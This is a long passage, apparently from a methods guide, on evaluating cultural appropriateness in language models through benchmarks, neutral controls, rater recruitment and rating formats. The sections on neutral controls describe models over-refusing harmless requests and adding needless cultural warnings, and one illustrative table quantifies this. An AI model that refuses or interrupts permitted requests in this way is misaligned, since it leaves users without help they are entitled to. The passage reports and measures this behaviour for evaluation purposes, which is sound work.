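The score also ignores the direction of a difference. A model whose answers split 36% to 64% would also score 0.71, although it reverses the country's majority view while the first model exaggerates it. A model that splits 50/50 would score higher than either, at 0.83, and would get the same score for a country with the opposite proportions. A model can therefore do well on this test by splitting its answers evenly, without knowing anything about any country.

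*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers with real values for many countries on six cultural dimensions. Some models gave similar answers for all countries, near the middle of almost every scale. The study concludes that comparing a model's answers with a country's real values is insufficient, and its own measure also includes how far the model's answers for that country depart from the global average.

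A more basic objection is that the model's answers may not be stable enough to compare with anything. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions and varied only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options and by switching between asking for an option's number and asking for its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

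The same researchers had models choose between job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. The models' preferences shifted when they had to give reasons first, when the rating scale had more points, and when the prompt gave them the role of career coach instead of hiring manager. The researchers didn't test rewording the survey questions, but they cite earlier work by Röttger and colleagues in which small changes in wording had large effects.

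Khan and colleagues examined a claim that GPT-4o values the lives of people from some countries above others. GPT-4o showed such a ranking on a four-point scale that forced a choice, but when they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

People's answers also depend on how a survey is laid out, so evaluators could give the model the exact form that respondents saw. The score would then be well defined, but it would only describe how the model fills in that one form, which its users will never ask it to do. Khan and colleagues say their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and they cite several studies in which researchers argue that models' preferences are stable in narrow cases. Newer models may also answer more consistently than the ones Khan's team tested.

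Anyone using a survey score can check this by running every question in several orders and formats and publishing the range. If the model in the example split 95/5 with "agree" first and 80/20 with "agree" last, its similarity to the country would be 0.71 or 0.90 depending on the order. With a range that wide, an evaluator couldn't conclude which of two models is closer to that country unless the gap between them were larger than the range. Khan and colleagues also recommend that evaluators register their method in advance, so that they can't pick the format with the most convenient result.

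### Translated prompts and local ones

When no existing test fits, evaluators have to write prompts. They first decide whether to translate one set into every language or have people in each place write their own. Translation keeps the questions the same, which allowed *Global PIQA* to compare languages, but it also keeps the original author's assumptions. Oh and colleagues mention sentiment analysis of beer reviews, a standard type of task that is irrelevant where alcohol is prohibited. They also say that English-language benchmarks overlook polishing the English of non-native writers, a task millions of people need.

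OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 locally written questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover ten areas, such as food, law and literature. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, including journalists, scholars and artists. For each question, the experts wrote an ideal answer, an English translation and a list of criteria with points for each.

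A model grades each response by deciding whether it meets each criterion. If a question has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, a response that meets the first and last gets 7 out of 10. Weighting lets experts give more points to the criteria that matter most, but a response with one unforgivable line can still score high, just as it can when the score is the share of criteria met.

OpenAI then tested each of the experts' questions on its strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of these models failed. This leaves room for later models to improve. But because the easier questions were removed, a score of 40% isn't an estimate of how often Indian users get a good answer.

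OpenAI cautions that the questions differ between languages, so a higher score in Tamil than in Odia doesn't show that a model is better at Tamil. It also cautions that the test could put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors' models, because it selected questions that its own models failed. OpenAI intends to use the benchmark mainly to track one family of models over time. This avoids the first problem but only partly avoids the second, since a newer model may share its predecessors' weaknesses.

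Evaluators who need to compare languages and also respect local priorities can translate a shared core of prompts about situations that occur everywhere, such as a death, a wedding or a late payment, and add local prompts whose results they report separately. Someone in each place should be free to change any detail in the shared prompts that makes no sense there, as long as the evaluators record the change.

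### Everyday tasks and hidden cues

Most cultural tests consist of direct questions about culture. Oh and colleagues call this a "trivia-centered paradigm" and argue that culture matters just as much in tasks that evaluators regard as neutral. In Korea, for example, a professional email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, which a test that rewards brevity would penalize. Their position paper doesn't measure how often such mismatches occur, but *TALES* gives a reason to take the argument seriously, because models that got customs wrong in their stories could answer questions about the same customs.

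*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on a larger scale, with 5,500 test cases across ten countries. Of these, 4,500 test whether a model resists harmful requests, and 1,000 test whether it notices a cultural problem that the user hasn't mentioned. In one of the cultural cases, a user asks for help with a bigger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw bread away in Türkiye, where people consider this disrespectful. Others involve chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where the flowers signify death, and red ink on name tags in South Korea.

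To produce these scenarios, the researchers first had a language model with web search propose sensitivities in six categories, such as gifts, funerals and local laws, and write a short query that broke each norm. A second model screened the results. Two native speakers per country then ranked the candidates, and the researchers kept the best 20 for each country. For each of these, a model wrote longer scenarios in which the problem was a minor detail of an ordinary request, and the native speakers chose five, for a total of 100 scenarios per country. All 20 native speakers had lived in their country for at least 15 years and had a degree, and half were co-authors of the paper.

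The score is the share of relevant responses in which the model recognizes the problem. Ten leading models averaged 83.2% on the short queries but only 49.9% on the longer scenarios, which contained the same problems, and every model did worse on the scenarios. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored 84.9% and 83.9% on the short queries but 64.4% and 25.4% on the scenarios, so a buyer who saw only the short-query results would have thought them about equally good.

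The longer prompts differed in length and framing as well as in how well they hid the problem, so Choi and colleagues don't attribute the fall to any one cause. Their method would also miss any taboo that no model or website mentions, because the native speakers could only reject or rank what the model proposed in the first stage. IndQA began with the experts, which is better for finding what outsiders don't know to look for.

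A third approach is live red-teaming, in which local people try to make the model fail. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority organized an exercise in which participants from nine Asian countries tried to provoke culturally biased answers in English and in their own languages. Such an exercise can uncover failures that nobody had thought to test for, but it can't show how common they are, because the participants are looking for them. Adversarial medical questions written to expose bias have the same limitation.

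Evaluators can learn more from a failure if they write several versions of a prompt. For the condolence messages in Java, a set might look like this.

| Version | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "In a Javanese office, may I mention a deadline in a condolence message?" | The model doesn't know the norm |
| Explicit cue | "Write to my supervisor in Yogyakarta, whose mother has died." | It knows the norm but doesn't apply it when writing |
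| Implicit cue | The same request in Indonesian, with the supervisor called Bu Sari and no place named | It doesn't work out which culture is relevant |
| Embedded detail | "Draft today's emails. Bu Sari's mother died last night, and I also need her budget figures by noon." | It misses the problem when busy with something else |
| Neutral control | "Draft today's emails. Bu Sari is back from leave, and I need her budget figures by noon." | It sees a problem where there is none |

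Each entry in the third column holds only if the model passed the versions above it, except the control's entry, which doesn't depend on the other versions. Evaluators also have to choose the language of the prompt. Choi and colleagues compared local-language prompts with English ones in seven countries and found almost identical averages (47.5% for both). Models did slightly better in the local language in the three European countries and slightly better in English in Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan. Evaluators should still use the language their users write in, since a message in English can't contain a mistake in Indonesian forms of address.

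The number of prompts limits what evaluators can conclude. With 100 independent prompts and a true rate of 50%, chance can move a score by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Most categories in XL-SafetyBench have 15 scenarios per country, which raises the figure to about 25 points. The uncertainty is larger than that because each group of five scenarios concerns the same norm, and a model with no information about that norm will probably fail all five. Fifteen scenarios about three norms provide closer to three independent pieces of evidence than fifteen, so adding norms reduces uncertainty more than adding scenarios about each norm.

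### Neutral controls

Every scenario in the cultural part of XL-SafetyBench contains a problem, so a model could score very well by adding a long list of local taboos to every answer, even though users would soon tire of the lists. To detect this behavior, evaluators need neutral controls, which are prompts that resemble the others but contain nothing objectionable. Controls also reveal over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it mentions religion, death or another sensitive subject.

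The invented figures below show how much controls can change the comparison between two models. In this example, 5% of real requests contain a cultural problem.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warns when there is a problem | 76% | 64% |
| Warns when there is none | 40% | 4% |
| Useful warnings per 1,000 requests | 38 | 32 |
| Needless warnings per 1,000 requests | 380 | 38 |
| Share of warnings that are useful | 9% | 46% |

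Without controls, model A looks 12 points better than model B. Adding controls shows that, per 1,000 requests, A catches six more problems than B but also interrupts people unnecessarily 342 more times. Most users would probably prefer B, though a diplomatic service might not.

Among the tests above, NormAd's neutral scenes come closest to such controls. In these scenes, the behaviour neither follows nor breaks a norm of the country. Even when the prompt included the rule, five of the best models labelled only 42% of these scenes correctly on average, compared with 98% for people. This suggests that models of that period tended to find cultural significance where there was none. But the models only had to judge the behaviour in each scene, so the results can't show whether a model would refuse to help or lecture the user.

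Writers can make a good control by changing the one detail that causes the problem, as in the last two rows of the Java table. Someone from the community should confirm that the new version is harmless, since a number of flowers chosen to replace an unlucky one may be unlucky too.

Counting irrelevant or incoherent answers separately also helps, because they can look like good behaviour. In the part of XL-SafetyBench that tests harmful requests, attacks on CroissantLLM, a small French model, succeeded only 8.0% of the time, but 62.9% of its responses were irrelevant or incoherent. The model was mostly failing to produce a usable answer rather than refusing to help with harm.

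### Names and wording can pass for cultural grounding

Even well-chosen prompts can produce responses that look more local than they are. Apart from its names and places, a story about Sari in Yogyakarta might be the same one the model would have written about Sarah in Boston. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the apparent culture in models' writing is superficial in this way. They collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The outputs covered 18 occupations and included stories and news reports.

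An automatic system picked out cultural markers in the stories and reports, such as place names, dishes, festivals and personal names. A language model then rated, from 1 to 7, how relevant each marker was to the English-, French- and Chinese-speaking contexts. On average, markers scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the context that matched the language of the text than for the others. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the models had adapted to each culture.

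Feng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, under three conditions, to predict which language each marker came from. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the three languages. Random guessing would give 0.333.

| What the classifier received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original marker | 0.991 |
| Its English translation | 0.721 |
| The translation with names masked | 0.558 |

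The first result is nearly perfect simply because Chinese text is in Chinese. Markers in the Chinese outputs included *The Little Prince*, a French book, and Harvard University. Translation into English removes the language clue, but it also turns *montre à gousset* into "pocket watch", which could come from anywhere. For the last condition, the researchers replaced every name of a person, place, organization, event or work of art that their software detected with the word "entity". This would remove the part of "Grandma Li" that identifies her as Chinese.

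The two controls removed about two thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Masking also removes names with real cultural content, such as a festival that a story is about, so the last figure may understate how much cultural content the models' stories had. The remaining third doesn't prove that the models understood the cultures, since a classifier could recognize a French story from the word "croissant" alone.

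The evidence is also weaker than the number of outputs suggests, because this part of the audit uses only the 6.6% of stories and reports that contained any markers. Human raters and the scoring model agreed only weakly about how relevant a marker was (a weighted kappa of 0.28), and the human raters didn't agree much better with each other (0.38). But the result about translation and masking doesn't depend on those ratings, and it is more useful for designing an evaluation.

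Controls have to suit the language. In another part of the audit, the researchers deleted names and words such as "she" and "girl" to test whether a classifier could still identify a story's main character as female or male. Its score fell from 0.999 to 0.634 in English stories, where 0.5 is chance, but only from 0.998 to 0.994 in French stories, because French adjectives and participles also mark gender. Testing the masking only in English would have led to the wrong conclusion about French.

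Evaluators can adapt these controls for human raters. They might ask a model for condolence messages to supervisors in Java, Seoul and Lagos, translate all of them into one language, mask the names, and see whether raters from Java can pick out the message meant for Java. If they can't, the model has probably written one message and changed the names. Raters should also read the originals, because translation removes some of what they are judging, such as honorifics and tone.

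### When a ready-made test is enough

A ready-made test can be enough to reject a model. If the model gets wrong what people in a region eat, celebrate or avoid, hiring raters will only confirm, at greater expense, that it writes badly about them. Such a test can be enough to approve a model only if the errors that matter are all factual and the test covers the relevant community and language. For example, it can be enough for a tool that looks up public holidays, if the test includes the right country's calendar.

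Evaluators need human raters from a community before approving a model that writes open-ended text to or about that community, however well the model has done on fixed-answer tests. The best reason is the fall from 83.2% to 49.9% in XL-SafetyBench, where the models mostly had the knowledge but often failed to use it. Survey-based scores can't replace raters. They describe the opinions a model gives in a questionnaire, and a model could match a country's opinions on religion exactly and still send a grieving Christian family an Islamic prayer.

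For the company in Java, this means first running an everyday-knowledge test in Indonesian and dropping any model that does badly. The remaining models should then write messages from the company's own prompts, including some neutral controls, for Javanese office workers to read.

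## Recruiting raters who can judge for a culture

The condolence messages for Java will go to office workers, so office workers there should judge them. For other systems the choice of raters is harder, because the people who know a subject best may never use the system, and its mistakes may affect people who are neither experts nor typical users.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) involves the public in evaluating AI. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes a hypothetical exchange in which a woman in India asks a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a husband who sometimes hits her. She adds that she doesn't want to send him to jail. The chatbot replies in English that the law lets her complain to a protection officer or apply to a magistrate.

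A lawyer could confirm that this law exists. A helpline counsellor would notice that the reply ignores the woman's dilemma, and might offer her a confidential helpline number before mentioning the courts. Women who have lived with violent husbands might see a danger that both professionals missed, such as a husband who reads his wife's phone. Other residents of her city could judge whether the wording sounds natural and kind, but many would know little about the law or the danger.

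Subject experts catch errors that take training to see, but they also judge by the standards of their job. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had in-house safety experts and a diverse crowd of US raters label 350 chatbot conversations. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of the conversations. For 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", while the reverse happened for only 4%. These differences don't establish which group was right. The experts also define the guidelines for safety raters, so they may have been applying rules while the crowd gave personal opinions.

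People who are likely to use a chatbot are better at judging whether they could use an answer than whether it is accurate. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) asked regular chatbot users in India to rate answers to health questions. These raters felt confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness but found accuracy hard to judge, which is unsurprising because people usually ask health questions when they don't know the answers.

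Residents have an advantage over outsiders in recognizing stereotypes. Hamna and colleagues cite a study by Hall and colleagues in which annotators from outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated depictions of it as representative. But residents who belong to the majority can overlook what members of a minority would notice.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, simulated what happens when a minority has no say in choosing a language model. They drew groups at random from their US participants, had each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how other people rated that model. Judged by the average rating across the whole population, groups of 100 white people appeared to choose a better model than representative groups of 100 did, but a worse one for people who weren't white.

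It makes sense to give each kind of rater the criteria they can judge, as medical evaluators have done with physicians, equity experts and consumers. Clinicians could mark a health chatbot's accuracy and safety, and likely users could mark whether they understood the advice and could follow it. The evaluators should report the two sets of marks separately, because in a combined average a dangerous answer could score well if users found it easy to follow.

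### Deciding who belongs to a cultural group

Evaluators who want Javanese raters need a way to tell who is Javanese, and published datasets offer little guidance. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported raters' demographics as well as their geographical background. Only eight qualified, and none recorded which culture the raters felt they belonged to.

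The table lists the main proxies for cultural background, from most to least useful for judging appropriateness. The values survey comes last because it serves a different purpose.

| Proxy | What it captures | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Groups that aren't countries, such as Javanese or Tamil people | A person may feel Javanese without ever having lived in Java |
| Country of longest residence | Long exposure to local customs | The long stay may have ended decades ago |
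| Country of birth | Early upbringing | Some people emigrate as infants |
| Current residence | Contact with present-day life | Some residents have only just arrived |
| Nationality | Legal ties | Some people have two, or hold one from a country they barely know |
| Values survey | The rater's own values | It doesn't test knowledge of customs |

The order of the four geographical proxies mostly follows Saakyan and colleagues, although they rank longest residence and birth equally. They rank current residence lower because a recent immigrant may not have had time to absorb the culture. They distrust nationality because people with more than one nationality may report whichever earns them the most on crowd-work platforms. Their comparisons of proxies in three datasets also gave this order some support.

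Self-identification should come first because questions about countries can't distinguish a Javanese rater from a Balinese one. It works best alongside a question about residence. For the Java company, screeners could ask people whether they consider themselves Javanese, where they have lived longest, and whether they have worked in an office in Java in the past few years.

A values survey measures raters' values directly, unlike the other proxies. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had every rater complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 36 statements about matters such as loyalty, purity and care for others. According to Saakyan and colleagues, earlier studies found that individual moral values predict safety ratings better than demographic categories do, but collecting them is expensive. Such a survey is useful for describing a rater pool, but using it to admit raters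 would be circular, because the evaluators would select people who match their own idea of the culture.

### The Inglehart-Welzel map

A pool with a few raters from each of many countries is hard to analyse country by country, so researchers often group countries together. Many use a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based on the World Values Survey. It places each country on two axes:

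- Traditional versus secular: people in countries at the traditional end attach more importance to religion, family ties and deference to authority.
- Survival versus self-expression: people in countries at the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those at the other end give more weight to tolerance, personal freedom and a say in decisions.

The two axes account for over 70% of the variation between countries in the survey's answers. The map groups countries into cultural zones, and the countries in each zone share values and aspects of their history, religion or economy. The zones don't always follow geography. For example, the Latin America zone includes both Guatemala and the Philippines.

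Saakyan and colleagues looked for gaps in rater pools by plotting the raters from all eight datasets on the map. They found few raters from countries that are both traditional and high in self-expression, or both secular and high in survival values. A rater's zone modestly helped predict safety ratings in most of the datasets. The researchers preferred the map to Geert Hofstede's older cultural dimensions, which came from a survey of IBM employees that nobody has repeated on a comparable scale.

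Two of the criticisms that AlKhamissi and colleagues make of benchmarks also apply to the map. It treats countries as cultures, although their borders come from politics and colonial history, and it reduces each country to a single point, which hides disagreement within it. The 70% figure doesn't resolve these criticisms, because it describes differences between countries, not among people within a country.

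Still, a person's country is related to their values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe) a person came from, using their answers to a large international values survey. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Telling neighbouring countries apart would probably be harder.

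A more basic limitation for judging cultural appropriateness is that the map describes values, not customs. A Guatemalan rater may share many attitudes with a Filipino one but would not know whether a condolence message suits an office in Manila. Evaluators can use the map to check that a pool of raters covers a wide range of values, for example when testing whether people find a text offensive, but not to determine who is qualified to judge local manners.

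### How three datasets recruited their raters

Later studies of cultural differences among raters build on DICES, D3CODE and PRISM, three datasets from 2023 and 2024. All three use English. DICES has two parts with different designs.

| Dataset | Raters | Where they came from | What they rated | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 173 | United States and India | 990 chatbot conversations | 60 to 70 |
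| DICES-350 | 123, or 104 after quality checks | United States | 350 chatbot conversations | All of them |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 21 countries in eight regions | 4,554 social media comments | At least 24, with three or more per region |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Their own 8,011 chatbot conversations | One |

Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES-990 to compare raters from two countries and DICES-350 to compare groups of raters within one. For DICES-350, they wanted equal numbers in 12 groups, which combined three age bands with four ethnic categories. They then removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Those removed included six of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. The final pool had 49 people in the youngest age band and 27 in the oldest. Evaluators who need a minimum number of raters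 in each group should therefore recruit extra people and count again after the quality checks.

Davani and colleagues aimed for at least 500 people per region and 100 per country, and met these targets everywhere except South Korea and Qatar. They also wanted at least 15% of each region's raters to be 50 or older, because older people are less likely to do online work but feel the effects of technology just as much. According to their figures, they missed this target in Latin America (13%) and sub-Saharan Africa (10%).

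The regions are rough groupings. Ghana and Nigeria represent all of sub-Saharan Africa, partly because the survey panel could reach people there. Singapore is in the "Indian Cultural Sphere", although most of its citizens are of Chinese descent. Davani and colleagues recruited by current residence, and foreigners far outnumber citizens in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so their Arab region may include recent arrivals from South Asia. They accepted only people who reported a high level of English, which in Egypt or Vietnam probably favours the well educated. They also didn't ask about caste, which can strongly affect how Indian raters see a text.

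Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. They matched their UK and US samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, then ran 33 separate studies in other countries so that places with many active workers wouldn't dominate. The participants still skew white, Western and educated. Agarwal and colleagues point out that over 65% are white and more than 40% are from the UK or US. The UK and US share is partly a result of the design, because each matched sample needed at least 300 people, and two samples of that size make up 40% of the 1,500 participants.

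### Crossed and nested designs

These datasets also differ in who rated what. In a crossed design, raters from every group rate the same items. DICES-350 is fully crossed, since every rater judged every conversation. DICES-990 and D3CODE are also crossed, because raters from every country or region rated each item, though each person saw only some of the items. In a nested design, each group rates only its own items. PRISM is nested down to the individual, since no two participants rated the same conversation.

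Suppose raters in Java reject 20% of the messages a model wrote for Java, and raters in Lagos reject 35% of those it wrote for Lagos. The model may be worse at writing for Lagos, or the Lagos raters may be stricter. A study in which each group rates only the messages written for its own culture can't separate these explanations. If both groups also rated the same 50 English messages, the evaluators could compare their rejection rates on those. A similar gap would suggest that the Lagos raters are stricter.

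*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of a nested design. It tested models on prompts that combine a picture with a short question. One prompt asks whether to give someone the clock in the picture, and clocks are a taboo gift in Chinese culture. The study covered six Asian countries and territories, and three local raters judged each response in the sample. Agreement among raters was almost perfect in Bangladesh and in Singapore, but only moderate in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Norms may be more disputed in India than in Singapore, or the Singaporean items may just have been easier to judge.

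Despite this weakness, a nested design is usually the better choice for cultural appropriateness. Raters in Lagos have no basis for judging a message in Indonesian to a Javanese supervisor, so their ratings would add noise or stereotypes. A crossed design suits questions where everyone's reaction counts, such as whether a comment that anyone might read online is offensive. A small set of shared items gives a nested study some of the same benefit, if the items make sense to every group.

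### When crowd platforms reach too few people

In many countries, crowd platforms have hardly any workers. Agarwal and colleagues trained models to reflect the values of particular countries and tested them for five countries. They recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan to compare the trained models' answers with those of other models, but Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. For those two countries, the evidence that the training worked comes entirely from automated scoring.

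Even where a platform has enough workers, they may not be representative of their country's population. Davani and colleagues note that ratings reflect the social strata that overlap most with a country's data workforce. Two thirds of the Korean raters that one company supplied for Pluralis were in Seoul. All four of the company's Hindi raters and all four of its Tamil raters in India were Hindu, although religious insensitivity featured more in the Indian prompts than in those from elsewhere. A Muslim reader might have objected to responses that these raters approved.

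Recruiting more raters from the same source doesn't correct for the people that source misses. Suppose 40% of a country's adults are urban and online, and 30% of them would reject a certain message, compared with 60% of everyone else. The true rejection rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48%. A platform that reaches only the urban, online group will produce a figure near 30%, and ten times as many raters will make that figure more precise but no closer to 48%. Weighting the results can help only if the pool includes some rural or offline people.

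Agarwal and colleagues' evaluators were mostly young and male. To try to reduce this bias, they asked which response was more typical of values in the country, instead of which one the evaluator preferred. A young man may well know what his grandmother would think, but his answer is second-hand, and a response may seem typical to him because it fits a stereotype. A company that uses this kind of question should also ask raters for their own reaction.

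### Pay, privacy and offensive material

Pay affects fairness and who takes part. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour everywhere, and Agarwal and colleagues paid $8, which is worth far more in India than in Japan. Davani and colleagues paid above the local market rate and followed each country's minimum-wage rules. However, rates that differ by country give people a reason to misreport where they are from.

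When raters are paid per task, their hourly pay depends on how long each task takes. Hamna and colleagues paid 20 rupees for each evaluation, and their raters also had to record spoken explanations. If an evaluation takes six minutes, that comes to 200 rupees an hour, but at twelve minutes it is 100. People running an evaluation can avoid underpaying raters by timing a pilot before they set the rate.

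Evaluators need raters' personal details to know whom a pool leaves out, but in some places those details can put raters at risk. Davani and colleagues set no quota for non-binary people because collecting data on who is non-binary isn't safe in many countries, and they didn't ask about sexual orientation. Aroyo and colleagues let raters decline any demographic question. Small pools need extra care because coworkers could probably recognize the only Catholic in a group of four from a published description that also gives ages and home regions.

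Some raters also have to read insults and threats, often aimed at people like themselves. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, annotators knew beforehand that they might see offensive content and could skip items or leave at any time. Two companies supplied raters for Pluralis. One asked raters to opt in and ran a confidential helpline, while the other limited screen time, rotated tasks and provided counsellors.

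Raters' right to skip items is important, but skipping can distort the results. If Dalit raters, whose castes have long been treated as untouchable, skip the most hurtful posts about caste, the remaining ratings will come from people those posts hurt less. Evaluators should count skipped items by group and treat a high count as a warning about the content, not as missing data.

### Recruiting through community organizations

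Local organizations can supply knowledge that crowd platforms lack. Between June and August 2025, Hamna and colleagues worked with CIP and Karya in India to build Samiksha, a health benchmark in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Karya offers paid digital work to people with few other opportunities.

They first interviewed five health charities and other civil-society organizations, most of which had already deployed chatbots. The organizations could spare a few hour-long sessions but didn't have time to write model answers or score responses. Their advice sometimes conflicted. One favoured a reassuring, slightly optimistic reply, while another wanted complete facts with references. The organizations also reported that community health workers like short answers, whereas patients and carers prefer longer, more comforting ones. Researchers who had consulted only one organization could easily have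 mistaken its preference for the whole community's.

Karya then recruited 15 native speakers to write questions, such as whether wearing jeans at night makes a woman less likely to have children. A group of 23, including 12 of the writers, judged three models' answers. The writers were 19 to 36 years old and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. Recruiting through communities brought in local languages and worries that an outsider might not have thought of, but no older writers, even though one of the eight topics was care of the elderly. The five organizations were not paid, which Hamna and colleagues plan to change as the project grows.

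CIP describes a much larger version, with more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations. The organizers also showed experts a sample of the community's ratings. CIP reports that the two groups' judgements aligned but gives no figures. Separate results for each criterion would be useful, since accuracy was the criterion that raters in the smaller study found hard to judge.

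### What a sample of raters permits evaluators to claim

AlKhamissi and colleagues object that a rater's choices reflect one person's relationship with a tradition, not the tradition itself. Adding a second and third rater doesn't change this, so it's wrong to treat agreement among the three as a culture's judgment.

No single rater can represent a culture, but a well-drawn sample of raters can show how opinions are distributed across it, as a good poll does for voters. The World Values Survey typically interviews at least 1,200 people per country, face to face, in nationally representative samples. Hardly any rater pool comes close to that standard. Even Kirk and colleagues' census-matched samples consist of people who had signed up to Prolific, and matching them on age, ethnicity and gender doesn't make them typical in other ways.

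Smaller pools can still support useful claims. If three Javanese raters independently explain that a message would offend a grieving family, the company knows that the problem exists, though not how common it is. To estimate what share of Javanese office workers would object, it needs something close to a random sample of them. Sampling also can't settle whose view should prevail. A community may defer to its elders or clergy about funerals, and a poll of office workers wouldn't reveal what those elders or clergy think.

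Suppose the company recruits 60 office workers through a staffing agency and 12 of them reject a message that ends with an Islamic prayer. The company can report that 20% of its raters rejected the message and describe who the raters were, but it can't conclude that 20% of Javanese people would reject it or that Javanese culture accepts it. If the 12 include 9 of the 10 Christians in the pool, though, the company has good reason to change the message, even without knowing what percentage of people in Java would reject it.

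## Setting the rating task and the number of raters

The office workers in that example only accepted or rejected each message. The company could also ask them to score a message, choose between two, mark the faulty words or explain their opinion. These tasks take different amounts of time, and each leaves out some information.

### Forms a rating can take

| Format | Cost | What it reveals | What it misses |
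|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Little time or training | The share of raters who object | How serious the problem is, and where |
| Scale, such as 1 to 5 | Slightly more thought | Degrees of quality | Whether two raters mean the same thing by a 4 |
| Choice between two responses | Reading two responses for one answer | Which response is better | Whether either is acceptable |
| Marking faulty words | Often a minute or more for a short passage | Where the errors are, and how many | Omissions, unless raters can note them separately |
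| Free explanation | Time to write, read and perhaps translate | The reason for an objection | How common the objection is, until someone sorts the answers |

Aroyo and colleagues added "unsure" to their yes-or-no questions so that raters didn't have to guess. They also divided safety into narrow questions, such as whether a conversation contained misinformation, so a "yes" showed why the rater thought the conversation was unsafe.

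Raters in machine translation usually either give a single overall score or classify every error. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Error Span Annotation* that translators of any level can give overall scores quickly but less reliably, while classification takes longer and requires experts. They propose that raters mark the faulty passages, say how severe each error is and then give an overall score. In a test on 12 translation systems, this method was faster and cheaper than full classification and matched its quality.

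The *JuICE* raters similarly labelled each marked error as cultural or linguistic, explained it and rated its seriousness. The researchers later sorted the errors into finer categories. People found an average of 2.26 errors per response, of which 0.60 were highly serious. With the seriousness ratings, an evaluator can distinguish a response with three minor errors from one with a single very serious one.

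Raters in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) took 58 seconds to mark each short segment of text, or 52 seconds when an AI system had already marked possible errors. They agreed more when they used the AI's marks, but largely because they had started from the same suggestions. Raters judging cultural appropriateness should work without such help, because saving six seconds per segment doesn't justify letting a model's suggestions influence which parts of the text they examine.

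Obvious errors can distract raters from subtle ones. In *JuICE*, only 36.1% of the errors that people found in Bengali responses were thick, compared with 69.7% in American English ones. The researchers suggest that frequent language mistakes in the Bengali text may have drawn attention away from cultural problems. It might help to have raters read each response once for language and again for culture.

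Choosing between two responses is often easier than scoring one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. The researchers used different prompts to produce three levels of quality for each task. Rankings based on the lawyers' choices correlated at 0.908 with the intended order, while rankings based on their rubric scores correlated at only 0.150. Choosing also took less than half the time. The difference was smaller for individual judgements, which favoured the response intended to be better 67% of the time with choices and 54% with rubrics.

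Raters agree more often on choices than on scores partly because a choice has fewer possible answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five people judging the beauty of images all made the same choice for 42.4% of pairs, but gave identical scores on a five-level scale to only 5.7% of images. When the researchers converted the scores into choices between the same pairs, the gap in agreement was much smaller (a kappa of 0.373 for real choices and 0.306 for converted scores).

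Choosing between two messages also can't show that either is good enough to send. Raters in Java might prefer one condolence message to another even if both would offend the family. For the company's purpose, the best main question is probably "Would you send this message unchanged?" Raters who answer no can mark the faulty words, note anything missing and explain the problem. This limits the slower work to rejected messages. The company can add comparisons if it has to choose between two acceptable models.

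Raters' explanations also help to interpret their scores. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) gave GPT-4 each rater's label and explanation and had it produce a score from 0 to 100 using a rubric. The new scores aligned well with experts' scores and helped to separate real disagreement from differences in how raters used the scale. For cultural judgements, though, the scores would depend partly on how the model understands a custom, not only on the rater's view of it.

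### Why the same number can mean different things

People in the same situation may answer a question differently because they understand it or its answer options differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) call this differential item functioning in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, and illustrate it with an observation by the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala, which has the longest life expectancy in India, reported the most illness of any Indian state, while people in Bihar, which has much worse medical services, reported among the least. Americans reported even more illness than Keralites. Anyone relying on these answers would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three.

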